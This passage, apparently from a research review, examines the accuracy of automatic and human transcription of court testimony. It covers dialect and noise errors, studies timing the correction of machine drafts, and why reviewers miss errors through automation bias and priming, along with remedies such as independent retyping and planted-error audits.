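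Error rates can vary widely even among people with the same accent. Loakes describes a 2023 study in which Harrington and a colleague tested one system on 99 such speakers and found error rates from 11.2% to 33%. A court's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the software will transcribe the next witness.

### How human transcribers compare

People make serious errors too, and the best-known evidence comes from working court reporters. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 27 Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, transcribed African American English. Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, and each reporter heard every sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. In a blog post about the study, Jones and Kalbfeld write that the reporters got 82.9% of the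 words right but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did what, or when or where it happened.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) gives the example of a witness who says, "That cop partner been got transferred." The stressed "been" means that the transfer happened long ago. One reporter transcribed the sentence as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." This error has all three traits that Harrington and colleagues worry about, but a person made it without any software. About 11% of the transcriptions were gibberish, which a later reader would at least notice.

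The reporters understood even less than they transcribed correctly. When the researchers asked them to paraphrase in standard English, they got about a third right. (The blog post also gives the share wrong as 77%, but the Inquirer's figure of 67% is consistent with a third being right.) Black reporters were not significantly more accurate at transcription than White ones.

In response to the Inquirer's article, the stenographers' association said that the questions about accuracy reinforced the importance of the court reporter's role (NCRA 2019). It also noted that the volunteers had transcribed selected sentences from tape. In court, a reporter hears the surrounding testimony and can ask a witness to repeat an answer, and the researchers had chosen the sentences for their dialect grammar, so ordinary testimony should produce fewer errors. However, the reporters in the study said the audio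 was better than they usually get in court, and many said they felt discouraged from interrupting. The 31% figure is probably too high for a typical hearing, but the study is good evidence that certified reporters misunderstand dialect constructions when they come up.

A reviewer correcting a machine draft may have the same difficulty. Someone who doesn't know the stressed "been" could listen to the recording several times and still hear "Ben". Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, found that both human and AI transcription services made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English, and that the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally relevant ways. Switching between human and AI transcription doesn't solve the problem by itself.

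Few of these errors lead to a complaint. The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?* reported in 2019 that Connecticut received 17,000 transcript requests in a year and that people challenged only 30 of the transcripts against the audio. The courts revised 13 of them.

Noise and dialect affect people differently. For *Transcription in noise* (2026), Harrington asked 135 members of the public to type up short extracts from mock police interviews, with three levels of added noise.

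| How easy the speech was to understand | Words right | Omissions, as a share of errors | Substitutions, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 84.4% | 57.2% | 34.4% |
| Moderate | 69.2% | 64.1% | 29.8% |
| Poor | 49.4% | 73.1% | 22.8% |

As the noise increased, people more often left words out instead of guessing. They still guessed, and the number of substitutions rose, although substitutions made up a smaller share of the errors. One participant turned a remark about never getting to know the people who worked somewhere into "It's hard when you spend all day working".

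The software in the 484-word body-camera sample showed the opposite pattern, as 54% of its errors were substitutions and 29% were omissions. The sample is tiny and the recordings were different, so this is only a hint that software fills in a word where a person would leave a gap. An omission can be just as harmful as a wrong word, but a person who marks it "(inaudible)" shows the next reader where to listen.

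### From police recordings to courtrooms

Body-camera results are a poor guide to a courtroom with separate microphones. In court, the speakers sit in known places, the equipment is fixed, and a judge can tell people to stop talking over each other. Separate channels should remove many of the errors in overlapping speech and speaker attribution, but only if the software uses them. If the court mixes the channels into one file before transcription, the draft loses most of this benefit, although a reviewer can still listen to the separate channels.

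Police interviews are a closer match to court hearings. As Harrington pointed out in 2023, the equipment is built for recording speech, there are few speakers, and they mostly take turns asking and answering questions. But a courtroom has more people and more interruptions, such as objections. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley removed every voice but one from their recordings, so their 10.3% figure doesn't include errors from overlapping speech.

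Better microphones won't do much to reduce the other errors. The software can still turn a clearly recorded half-finished word into "cookie", and it can still get unfamiliar accents and surnames wrong. Invented text could become more common if the software processes each channel separately, because the witness's microphone picks up little but room tone when the witness isn't speaking. No one seems to have tested this in a court.

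The few studies of real hearings show large improvements over time. Prasad, Nguyen and colleagues (2002) reported a 36% error rate on American hearings recorded with several microphones. In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, Saadany and Orăsan (2022) reduced errors in legal terms by adapting a general system to legal language and common courtroom phrases. The Irish rate of 2.2% in 2026 is encouraging, but that test covered accents within one country, and an average could hide a bad result for a small group of witnesses.

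If the Irish drafts had the same mix of errors as the Punjabi English ones, each 250-word page would contain about one substitution that made sense but changed the meaning. A one-hour hearing of 9,000 words would contain nearly 40. The real mix could be quite different, and the Irish court service could find out by sorting the 585 errors it has already counted by type.

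## Experiments on the time and accuracy of correcting a draft

Errors in a machine draft matter to a litigant only if they remain after review. Researchers have timed student interns, online workers, parliamentary editors and medical transcriptionists correcting drafts, and scored the results to find out how many errors remained. None of them were correcting court testimony, so the numbers below need some adjusting before they apply to a court.

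### When a draft is worth having

Without a draft, professional English transcription normally takes three to six hours per hour of audio, according to Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017), which describes a collection of transcribed debate speeches, gives about five hours for experienced transcribers. It also reports that starting from a machine draft could halve the time at similar quality. This finding came from working experience rather than a controlled test, but it agrees with the Ohio court's estimate of 50%.

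Correcting a bad enough draft takes longer than transcribing from scratch. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) gave drafts of varying quality to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The drafts saved time only when their word error rate (WER) was below about 30%. Above that, starting from scratch would have been faster, and the researchers warn that workers may not realize this.

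With a result like the Irish courts' 2.2%, a whole hearing should now fall well under the 30% threshold, though individual passages may still exceed it. The Ohio reporter who deletes rapid dialogue and retypes it is in effect applying the threshold to each passage.

At the Icelandic parliament, a contractor normally types a first draft of each speech and the parliament's editors prepare it for publication. In *Manual Post-Editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018) gave the editors machine drafts instead for three days and analyzed 239 speeches, about eleven and a half hours of audio. Editing took 3.26 times the length of the audio, compared with 2.66 times for typed drafts the following week.

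They then fitted a straight line to the editing times:

seconds per word = 1.08 + 0.019 × D

D is the edit distance, the percentage of the text that differs between the machine draft and the published speech, calculated in the same way as WER. Typed drafts took 1.32 seconds per word, and the line reaches that time when D is 12.6%. The machine drafts averaged 24.2%, well above the level at which they would have taken the same time as typed drafts.

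I wouldn't lean on 12.6% too hard.

 

Fong and colleagues also fitted a line for editing time as a multiple of the audio's length (2.56 + 0.03 × D, where D is the edit distance), which puts the break-even point for machine drafts at an edit distance of only about 3%. Edit distance was also a weak predictor of time per word, with a correlation of 0.33, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation. Editors also spent time splitting speeches into paragraphs and looking up the bills that members mentioned, among other things.

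The Icelandic and American thresholds differ mainly because the studies used different alternatives for comparison. Gaur and colleagues compared correcting a draft with typing everything, while Fong and colleagues compared correcting a machine's draft with correcting a person's, without counting the contractor's typing time. If that typing took five times the length of the audio, the old process took about 7.7 hours of work per hour of speech and the machine-drafted one about 3.3. Even drafts that failed the 12.6% test would then have cut total labor by more than half. Edit distance is also a stricter measure than WER because it counts style and punctuation changes that an editor would make even to a perfect verbatim draft.

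The relevant threshold for a court depends on what the machine draft replaces. If it replaces a transcriptionist's typing from a recording, the 30% figure is the closer guide. If it replaces a stenographer's rough text, the Icelandic comparison is closer, and a scopist could spend longer on each transcript even while the court saves money overall.

Neither number holds in every case. In *Connecting Automated Speech Recognition to Transcription Practices*, Billings, McDonnell and colleagues (2025) tested drafts in Nasal, a language with about 3,000 speakers in Sumatra. The WER was 54% on one excerpt and 60% on the other, yet correcting the drafts was 11% to 32% faster than typing from scratch. Most fixes were to a single letter or word, and Nasal spelling isn't settled, so the WER overstated the work needed. The test involved only two transcribers, both among the paper's authors, and two excerpts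 of two and a half minutes, but it shows that WER can be a poor guide even to editing time, which it ought to predict best.

### The KIParla experiment

Even with more recent software, it's still unclear whether correcting a draft is faster or more accurate than transcribing by hand. Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026), in *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?*, tested 11 interns who transcribe for KIParla, a research collection of spoken Italian. Four counted as experts, which meant only that they had already transcribed at least 45 minutes of speech. Each intern spent 120 minutes transcribing one recording by hand and 120 minutes transcribing a different recording with a draft from Whisper's large model. The researchers recorded how many seconds of audio each person finished and compared the transcripts with versions an expert linguist had revised.

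| Transcriber | Experience | Seconds finished by hand | Seconds finished with draft | WER by hand | WER with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Novice | 212 | 284 | 20.9% | 29.8% |
| V | Novice | 185 | 251 | 32.7% | 22.4% |
| I | Expert | 254 | 290 | 20.1% | 24.5% |
| R | Novice | 185 | 191 | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| A | Expert | 232 | 195 | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| E | Expert | 503 | 465 | 15.9% | 18.0% |
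| N | Novice | 242 | 187 | 22.4% | 16.4% |
| O | Expert | 406 | 304 | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| L | Novice | 280 | 175 | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| U | Novice | 265 | 145 | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| S | Novice | 491 | 197 | 39.4% | 29.5% |

Seven of the 11 participants got through less audio with the draft, and the average fell from 296 seconds to 244. Yet Simonotti and colleagues conclude that the drafts increased speed, because their statistical model associates using a draft with about 27 more seconds of audio per half hour, an effect about as large as that of experience.

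The source of that gain is unclear. The model adjusts for the person, their experience and the type of conversation, but these adjustments probably don't explain it, because the same people worked in both sessions on the same mix of conversation types. Preparation explains some of the raw gap, since the interns spent the first part of the assisted session assigning Whisper's text to speakers. But they had averaged 246 seconds by hand after 90 minutes, so even allowing half an hour for preparation would produce only a tie. The paper also gives the experts' advantage as a negative coefficient, which suggests that this coefficient describes novices. If the other coefficient likewise describes manual work, the 27 seconds are an advantage for typing by hand. That is a guess, but the published counts give little reason to think that the drafts saved time.

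The average word error rate fell from 25.6% by hand to 22.1% with the draft, and seven people made fewer errors that way. The three with no previous experience (S, U and V) all improved by more than six percentage points. These rates are very high for human transcripts, probably because the recordings were casual conversation and the count includes hesitations and half-finished words.

There seems to have been a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Six of the seven people who got less far with the draft were more accurate, and three of the four who got further were less accurate. With 11 people this could easily be chance, but it would also make sense if some interns used the draft to save typing and others used it to check what they heard.

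The interns consistently fixed Whisper's nonsensical errors, such as "supernano" ("super dwarf") for "adesso prendiamo" ("now we take"). They seemed more likely to leave plausible mishearings in the text, such as "incontrato" ("met") for "incrociato" ("bumped into").

One important difference from court work is that KIParla transcripts use special notation for pauses, intonation, volume, drawn-out sounds and overlapping speech, which the interns had to add in both sessions. Transcribing by hand took them about 24 times the length of the audio, several times the professional norm. Much of that time must have gone on notation that courts don't want and Whisper doesn't produce, which would hide any time saved on the words themselves. Only one person had the same type of conversation in both sessions, so differences in difficulty could account for many of the individual results.

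Still, an earlier study by Gorisch and Schmidt (2024), which Simonotti and colleagues call the most comprehensive to date, also found that correcting a draft took about as much time and effort as transcribing manually. Who did the work mattered more than the method. This wasn't a direct comparison either, because the study used different recordings for the two methods. People differ widely in how fast they correct drafts. When Diarra and colleagues had ten people correct machine drafts in Bambara, a language of Mali, the fastest got through 66 short segments an hour and the slowest 21. If a court times one reporter with a draft and another without one, the difference will mostly reflect the reporters' own speeds.

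Transcribers' opinions also aren't enough to show whether correcting a draft saves time. Nine of the 11 KIParla interns found the assisted method at least slightly more practical, and those nine must include several who got less done with it. Correcting may well be less tiring than typing, which is a real benefit even when it doesn't save time.

### Professional review of dictated notes

The best evidence that review can work comes from medicine. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health care organizations. Software produced a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. This process is closer than those in the other experiments to how a machine draft becomes a certified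 court transcript.

| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Total errors | Errors that could affect care | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 7.4 | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors. Their corrected notes would meet the 99.5% accuracy that English Crown Court contracts require, if the contracts count errors the same way. They removed only 91% of the errors that could affect a patient's care, so those made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Missing words also rose from 35% of errors in the drafts to 38% after the transcriptionist's corrections and 41% in the signed notes.

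The true number of remaining errors is probably higher than the published one. To make the reference text, a student listened to the audio repeatedly with the transcriptionist's version in view, and could have repeated some of the transcriptionist's mistakes. Two people then marked the errors, and in a sample that both checked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Even double the published error rate after transcriptionist review would be below 1%.

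The doctors' signatures added much less. Transcriptionists leave a visible blank when they can't make out a word, and the doctor is supposed to fill it in. Sixteen signed notes still had blanks, and in three of them the missing word mattered clinically. Some doctors evidently signed without reading closely. A court should be wary of treating a signature as a second review unless it knows what the signer did.

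Dictation is also much easier to transcribe than testimony. One person speaks without interruptions or objections, knowing that somebody will type the words. The notes averaged 507 words over five minutes and 46 seconds, or about 88 words a minute including pauses, while testimony often runs at 150 or more. Unlike a reporter certifying testimony, the doctor who signs the note knows what the speaker meant. Zhou and colleagues could also check an unclear drug name against the patient's medication list. Clinical notes don't have to be verbatim, and the transcriptionists made changes of style to 83% of the notes, which would be improper in a witness's answer.

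A voice writer is the nearest courtroom equivalent, followed by a judge reading out a ruling. A 94% correction rate seems a reasonable hope for those two, but it is closer to a best case for cross-examination.

Medicine has since moved toward recording whole consultations, which sound more like a hearing. Elsayed (2026) reviews the research on these systems in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* and warns that doctors short of time may check the notes less carefully when the text looks good enough. But the systems usually summarize the conversation, so their error rates would be of little use to a court assessing verbatim transcripts.

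### Correcting while people are still talking

Zhou's transcriptionists could pause and replay the recording. A judge or a deaf juror who needs the text during the hearing can't wait for that, and people correcting live remove far fewer errors.

In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 60 people, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three to correct live captions for a ten-minute German science video with one professional speaker. On average, the groups reduced the word error rate by about a third, from 9.3% to 6.2%. The best group reached 5.2%.

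The video contained 1,381 words, so the draft had about 128 errors, or one every five seconds. A corrector has to notice the error, find it in the text and type the right word while the speaker carries on. Meanwhile, the corrector may miss any error in the next few seconds and cannot replay what was said. Fifteen participants mentioned trouble following the video again after a correction, and 16 mentioned editing conflicts with their teammates.

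Kuhn and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the work, including playing the audio to some group members 10 or 20 seconds late. None was significantly better than the others, although with five groups per method, the study could have missed a modest difference. Delaying the audio lets a corrector start later but doesn't give them more time for each sentence.

The correctors also understood less of what they heard. They answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, against 5.5 for people who had only watched it, and 22 of them said they had concentrated on spotting errors rather than on the content. That could be a handicap in court, where a dropped "not" may stand out only to someone following the testimony. Professionals would presumably do better than students, but a witness under cross-examination is harder to follow than a narrator with a script. Live corrections are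 useful for reading along, but the recording still needs a proper review afterward.

### Listening time sets a floor

The limit that listening puts on the Ohio reporter's savings applies to anyone who reviews a whole recording. If typing an hour of audio takes k hours, and the reviewer plays the recording at s times normal speed, then

largest possible saving = 1 − 1 / (k × s)

Typing a transcript from scratch normally takes a professional three to six hours per hour of audio, so a reviewer who plays the whole recording once at normal speed can save at most 67% to 83% of that time. Playing it at 1.5 times normal speed raises the limit to between 78% and 89%, but reviewers may then miss more errors, and fast or overlapping speech often needs slowing down. Better software can reduce the time spent on corrections, but it can't raise these limits because the reviewer still has to hear the whole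 recording.

Real reviewers take much longer than that. The Icelandic line implies that an editor with a perfect draft would still need 2.56 times the length of the audio, only about 4% less than with a typed draft. This is an extrapolation, since almost no draft was close to perfect. An hour of audio would then take 2.56 hours to edit, 49% less than the five hours needed to type it. The Icelandic editors were polishing speeches for publication, so a court reviewer who only had to match the words to the audio might be quicker.

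The first Icelandic equation shows why better drafts save so little time. Each word took about 1.1 seconds to check, whether or not it was right, and each change added about 1.9 seconds. A 1,000-word speech with 100 changes would therefore take 18 minutes of checking and just over three minutes of changes. Halving the number of changes would save about a minute and a half.

So if an agency reports that its reviewers finish an hour of testimony in 30 minutes, they must be playing it at double speed or faster, or not playing all of it. A court could find out which by asking for the playback records along with the transcript.

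Listening to only part of a recording can be sensible when nobody needs a certified transcript. In *Transcribing Against Time*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) designed software that picks, within a fixed time limit, the passages where a person is likely to fix the most errors per minute, and skips the rest. In a simulation with 104 minutes of recorded talks and a limit of 100 minutes, the best version removed 1,655 of 3,978 errors, or 42%. The simulation assumed that the person corrected every chosen passage perfectly. In a separate trial with 12 people, the share of edits that improved the text ranged from 29% to 85%.

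The software chose passages largely by the speech recognizer's confidence score for each word. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture missing words, since a word that isn't in the draft has no score. If a court used the same method to decide which parts of a hearing to check, it could skip a fluent sentence with high scores from which the recognizer had dropped the word "not".

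## Experiments on why reviewers miss errors and on what helps

A reviewer can play a whole recording and still sign a transcript that has "her house" where the witness said "his house." One explanation is automation bias, in which the reviewer checks less because the draft is usually right. After 30 good pages, they may speed up the audio, let their attention drift or stop replaying doubtful passages. The other explanation is priming, in which the reviewer listens but hears the words on the page because they have just read them.

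Requiring reviewers to play all the audio helps with automation bias, because they can't notice a mismatch in a passage they skipped. It doesn't help with priming, which happens while they listen. Replaying a passage with the draft on the screen may make priming worse, since the reviewer can take each replay as confirmation of the draft. At a House of Lords hearing, the linguist James Tompkinson compared the effect to misheard song lyrics (Public Services Committee, *Police transcription*, 2025). A listener can be sure of the wrong words until they see the real ones, because both fit the sound.

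### Why people check less

Most experiments on automation bias come from medicine and office work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow a system's wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias even in people doing a single task, when checking the machine's answer was hard work. Researchers had mostly expected it in people doing several tasks at once. Correcting a transcript is a single task of this kind, because the reviewer has to hold a few seconds of speech in memory, compare them with the text, and repeat this for hours.

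Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing mental load, which for a transcript might mean shorter shifts or software that highlights each word as it plays. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that, in an experiment with software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors, neither complex tasks nor interruptions affected how often automation bias caused errors.

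In the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures, supposedly suggested by an AI, against tables in company reports. Those who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Participants skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored it, and bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect.

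Transcript reviewers always face this imbalance, because leaving a word alone takes no effort, while changing it means stopping the audio, finding the word, typing and rewinding. Foot pedals and keyboard shortcuts may therefore improve accuracy as well as speed, although Beck and colleagues didn't test transcripts. Their participants had no audio, so the experiment can't show anything about priming.

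### The York correction experiment

In the experiment closest to a transcript reviewer's job, researchers at the University of York asked people to find and correct the errors in a speech recognition transcript. Harrington, in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, told the House of Lords that participants missed many errors, including some that changed the meaning significantly. Only 40% of participants corrected the draft where it had "Yeah I know" and the speaker had said "But yeah, no."

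This error is hard to hear because "no" and "know" sound the same. The audio differs from the draft only in having a quick "but" at the start and no short "I." A listener who expects "I know" could easily miss the "but" and imagine the "I." In a police interview, the draft would show the suspect acknowledging something they had denied.

Priming is a likely cause, but a participant who was only skimming would have missed the error too. To tell these causes apart, the researchers would need a second group to type the same passage without a draft. If most of that group also wrote "Yeah I know," the problem would be that the phrase is hard to make out. There is no mention of such a group in Harrington's evidence.

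No full account of the experiment appears to have been published. The evidence omits the number of participants, the share of all errors they caught, and whether any of them transcribed for a living. The number of participants matters because if there were 20, 40% would be eight people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Harrington presumably picked this example because so many people missed it, so the average error may have been easier to catch.

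Harrington (2024) had already called for tests of methods that combine human and automatic transcription in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*. The York group has not yet published its results in full. So far, they are good evidence that reviewers miss serious errors, but not a reliable measure of how many.

### Hearing words that aren't there

The evidence for priming itself is stronger, though it comes from much worse audio. In 1994 a New Zealander, David Bain, phoned the emergency services to report that he had found his family murdered. The call includes about four seconds of heavy breathing. A jury convicted Bain of the murders. Years later, a police officer digitizing the recording for a 2009 retrial thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had misheard. The retrial went ahead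 without those four seconds, and the jury acquitted Bain.

In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) played a 15-second extract of the call to 50 students. The students first listened without any suggestion about the breathing. The researchers then told them that some people heard a particular phrase there, and asked them to listen again. Half the students got "I shot the prick" as the first suggestion and "I can't breathe" as the second, and the other half got them in the opposite order. Everyone could replay the audio as often as they liked.

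Nobody heard "I shot the prick" on the first listening. After researchers suggested the phrase, about half thought Bain might have said it. In the group given this phrase first, nearly all who accepted it were confident about what they heard, and all but one of them changed their minds when the researchers suggested the other phrase.

The number of students who heard no words fell from 19 to 7 after the first suggestion. This is worrying for machine drafts because speech recognition sometimes produces sentences from background noise. A reviewer who reads an invented sentence while listening to a noisy pause may think they can faintly hear it.

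Fraser and Kinoshita conclude that a listener's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Courts rely on that confidence when lawyers and judges check a police transcript of an indistinct recording by listening to it themselves. A certificate on a machine-drafted transcript has the same weakness wherever the audio is unclear, because the signer may honestly believe they heard every word and still be wrong.

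Most courtroom speech is far clearer than four seconds of breathing, and a draft is unlikely to change how a reviewer hears a clear "no". Priming should mislead reviewers mostly in mumbled answers, whispered bench conferences and words obscured by a cough. These passages may take up only a few minutes of a hearing, but they are also where a draft is most likely to be wrong. Researchers have yet to establish how quickly the effect weakens as the audio improves, which matters more to courts than further tests on very bad recordings.

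### How many risky errors would remain

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. In an hour of testimony, or 9,000 words, the error rates from the Punjabi English interviews would put the number of substitutions that make sense but change the meaning at

9,000 × 10.3% × 60% × 32.4% ≈ 180

With the same mix of errors, the Irish courts' 2.2% error rate gives about 38 of these risky substitutions.

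| Share of risky errors the reviewer catches | Left per hour if 10.3% of the draft is wrong | Left per hour if 2.2% of the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 38 |
| 40% | 108 | 23 |
| 90% | 18 | 4 |
| 99% | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

The 40% comes from a single item, "Yeah I know," so that row is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 90% is close to the rate at which medical transcriptionists caught errors that could affect a patient's care. The 99% is not based on any measurement. A court that wanted at most one risky substitution an hour left in the transcript would need reviewers to catch about 99.4% of them in the worse draft, or 97.4% in the better one. These totals exclude dropped words.

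A reviewer's overall catch rate may overstate how often they catch errors that read fluently. In their study of live captions, Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to correct the errors that most affect comprehension. This tendency helps with garbled sentences but not with fluent sentences that are wrong. Helen Fraser told the Public Services Committee that people will probably accept a plausible wording unless they have a good reason to question it.

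### Whether better drafts make reviewers careless

If automation bias grows as drafts improve, some of the benefit of better software will disappear, but probably not all of it. A reviewer who catches 90% of the risky errors in the worse draft misses 18 an hour. They would miss as many in the better draft only if their catch rate fell to about 53%.

A master's thesis from Simon Fraser University in Canada suggests the opposite, that worse drafts make people less likely to notice errors. In *Errors?*, Bao (2023) had 18 people read phrases aloud from a screen and check what the software wrote. Each person did 30 phrases with no added errors, 30 with a 25% chance of an added error and 30 with a 50% chance. They could try once to correct each phrase by repeating part of it. They accepted a wrong result without trying to correct it on 5.6% of phrases with no added errors, 6.5% at the 25% setting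 and 8.1% at 50%. Bao calls this a "potential trend."

But these are shares of all phrases, and the later figures come from sessions with many more errors to miss. Participants used their correction attempt on 23.6%, 37.7% and 46.1% of phrases respectively. If they did so only when the text was wrong, they missed about 19% of the faulty phrases when Bao added no errors and about 15% at each of the two settings with added errors. On that assumption, participants were no worse at detecting errors in the drafts with added errors and may have been slightly better.

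The thesis therefore gives courts little reason to expect reviewers to become more or less careful as software improves. Its participants also checked text against words on a screen, with no recording to compare and nothing at stake. But Bao observed that people often overlooked errors in short words such as "and" and "the," especially in longer phrases. This probably applies to transcripts as well, where reviewers could miss errors in "not" for the same reason.

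On this evidence, a court should still prefer the most accurate draft it can get. It should also measure its reviewers' catch rate again after changing software, because a rate measured on a poor draft may not hold for a good one.

### Marking doubtful words

Researchers have tested whether underlining words with low confidence scores helps reviewers, and the results are disappointing.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, first ran 90 English recordings through nine speech recognition systems. For each transcript, they chose the confidence score cutoff that best separated right words from wrong ones, which a court couldn't do without already knowing the errors. Even so, only about half of the words below the cutoff were wrong, and about half of the errors were above it. The analysis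 left out 7,489 missing words, which have no scores, and counting them would make the results worse.

They then asked 36 students and researchers to correct three short German transcripts while the audio played once, with no replay. Participants reduced the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 16 people who commented on the underlining found it irritating, and seven said they came to ignore it.

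With the lighter underlining, the odds of a participant changing an error were 2.6 times as high if the software had marked it. Since the total didn't improve, the marks may have drawn attention away from other errors, or the software may have marked errors that people would have noticed anyway. The first possibility is more worrying for a court. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced errors, but participants also missed errors that the software didn't flag. A court reviewer could similarly assume that an unmarked "moody" is correct when the witness said "muddy."

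Court reviewers can pause and replay the audio, so they should catch more than half of the errors, and they might make better use of the underlining. Kuhn and colleagues doubt that underlining would help with replay either, but they tested only live correction. Until someone tests it with replay, underlining is best treated as optional. A court shouldn't let reviewers check only the underlined words.

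### A second transcriber who hasn't seen the draft

The most direct protection against priming is to have a second person type the passage without seeing the draft or the reviewer's version. Software can then list where the reviewer's version and the new one differ, and someone can listen to those parts again to settle the differences. For example, they would replay the audio where the reviewer left "Yeah I know" and the second person typed "But yeah, no."

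In evidence to the Lords, Harrington recommended checks by independent transcribers who don't know the case or any suggested wording. Forensic laboratories that transcribe very poor recordings already do something similar. A survey of experts in several countries found that almost all use at least two transcribers where possible, but they disagree about whether the second should check the first one's draft or write a separate one. The survey recorded good professional practice and did not test which method catches more errors.

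The separate version is preferable because, as Beck and colleagues point out, agreement between people who worked from the same machine suggestions can overstate the quality of the result. For example, two editors agree perfectly if both leave the erroneous "Yeah I know" in the text. An agency that advertises two rounds of human review should therefore say whether the second reviewer starts from the audio or from the corrected draft.

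Suppose the first reviewer leaves 18 risky errors in an hour of testimony. If the independent typist makes the same mistake in one of ten of those places, the comparison will miss about two errors and reveal the other 16. But the two people's mistakes won't always be independent. If neither knows the stressed "been" of African American English, both may write "Ben," and the comparison won't reveal the error.

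Fraser and Kinoshita found that offering listeners a more plausible alternative to a false phrase didn't reliably protect them from it. In the group that saw the false phrase "I shot the prick" first, nine of 25 listeners had heard "I can't breathe" without prompting, but only four still did after reading the false phrase. The person who settles a disagreement between two versions of a transcript should therefore write down what they hear before looking at either. If they hear nothing clear, they should mark the passage inaudible instead of choosing a version.

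Retyping an entire hearing would cancel the savings from the machine draft. Courts could limit retyping to disputed passages, poor audio and a random sample of everything else. The first step of the Fraser and Kinoshita experiment indirectly supports retyping, because nobody heard the false phrase before reading it. There still seems to be no direct comparison between retyping and ordinary review of machine-drafted testimony.

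### Planted errors and sample audits

A court can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to a draft and counting how many they fix. Bao's thesis used a version of this method. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used it to test AI systems that review scientific papers, by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

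Courts could test transcript reviewers in much the same way, though the catch rates of AI systems reading papers are no evidence of how well people correct transcripts. A court would take a carefully checked transcript of an old hearing, add errors like those its software makes, and give a reviewer the altered text and the recording. Using an old hearing keeps planted errors out of live records. The errors have to be realistic, such as a missing "not" or a wrong but plausible name. If the court plants nonsense words, reviewers will score well, but their scores won't show how often they catch the errors that matter.

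One transcript isn't enough for a reliable result. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. A small court would need to spread the test over many hearings or share test material with other courts. Some of the tests should also be unannounced, since reviewers probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

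Sample audits measure the errors that remain in real certified transcripts, and they work best for judging a whole process. If a reviewer has left 18 risky errors scattered at random through an hour of transcript, a ten-minute sample will contain three on average and has only about a 5% chance of containing none. If the reviewer has left two, about 70% of samples will contain none. A clean ten-minute sample is therefore fairly good evidence that a transcript isn't terrible, but it can't show that the transcript is excellent. Ten minutes from each of 30 hearings, the sample size suggested earlier, would contain about ten risky errors at the lower rate and 90 at the higher one, which is enough to distinguish the two rates.

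Planted errors and audits are both sound ways to measure missed errors, but no one has tested whether they also make transcript reviewers more careful. An audit also doesn't correct errors in passages that weren't sampled.

### Training and safety cases

Harrington and colleagues propose teaching police transcribers to recognize and correct errors that make sense and sound right. They haven't yet shown that this works, but it could plausibly help with some errors. For example, a reviewer who knows that software tends to complete half-spoken words can replay every passage where a witness breaks off, and one who knows that it drops short words can listen for "not" in every denial.

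General warnings about priming may help less. Most of Fraser and Kinoshita's participants were taking an introductory course in forensic linguistics, and all of them knew they were in a perception experiment. About half still accepted the false phrase. Training should probably give reviewers specific steps, such as covering the text and listening to a doubtful answer before reading it, rather than just telling them to be careful.

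Research outside transcription is somewhat encouraging. *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), lists training and an emphasis on accountability among the things that can reduce the bias. But the prescribing paper says that interventions so far, including attempts to get people to verify the software's output, have had little success.

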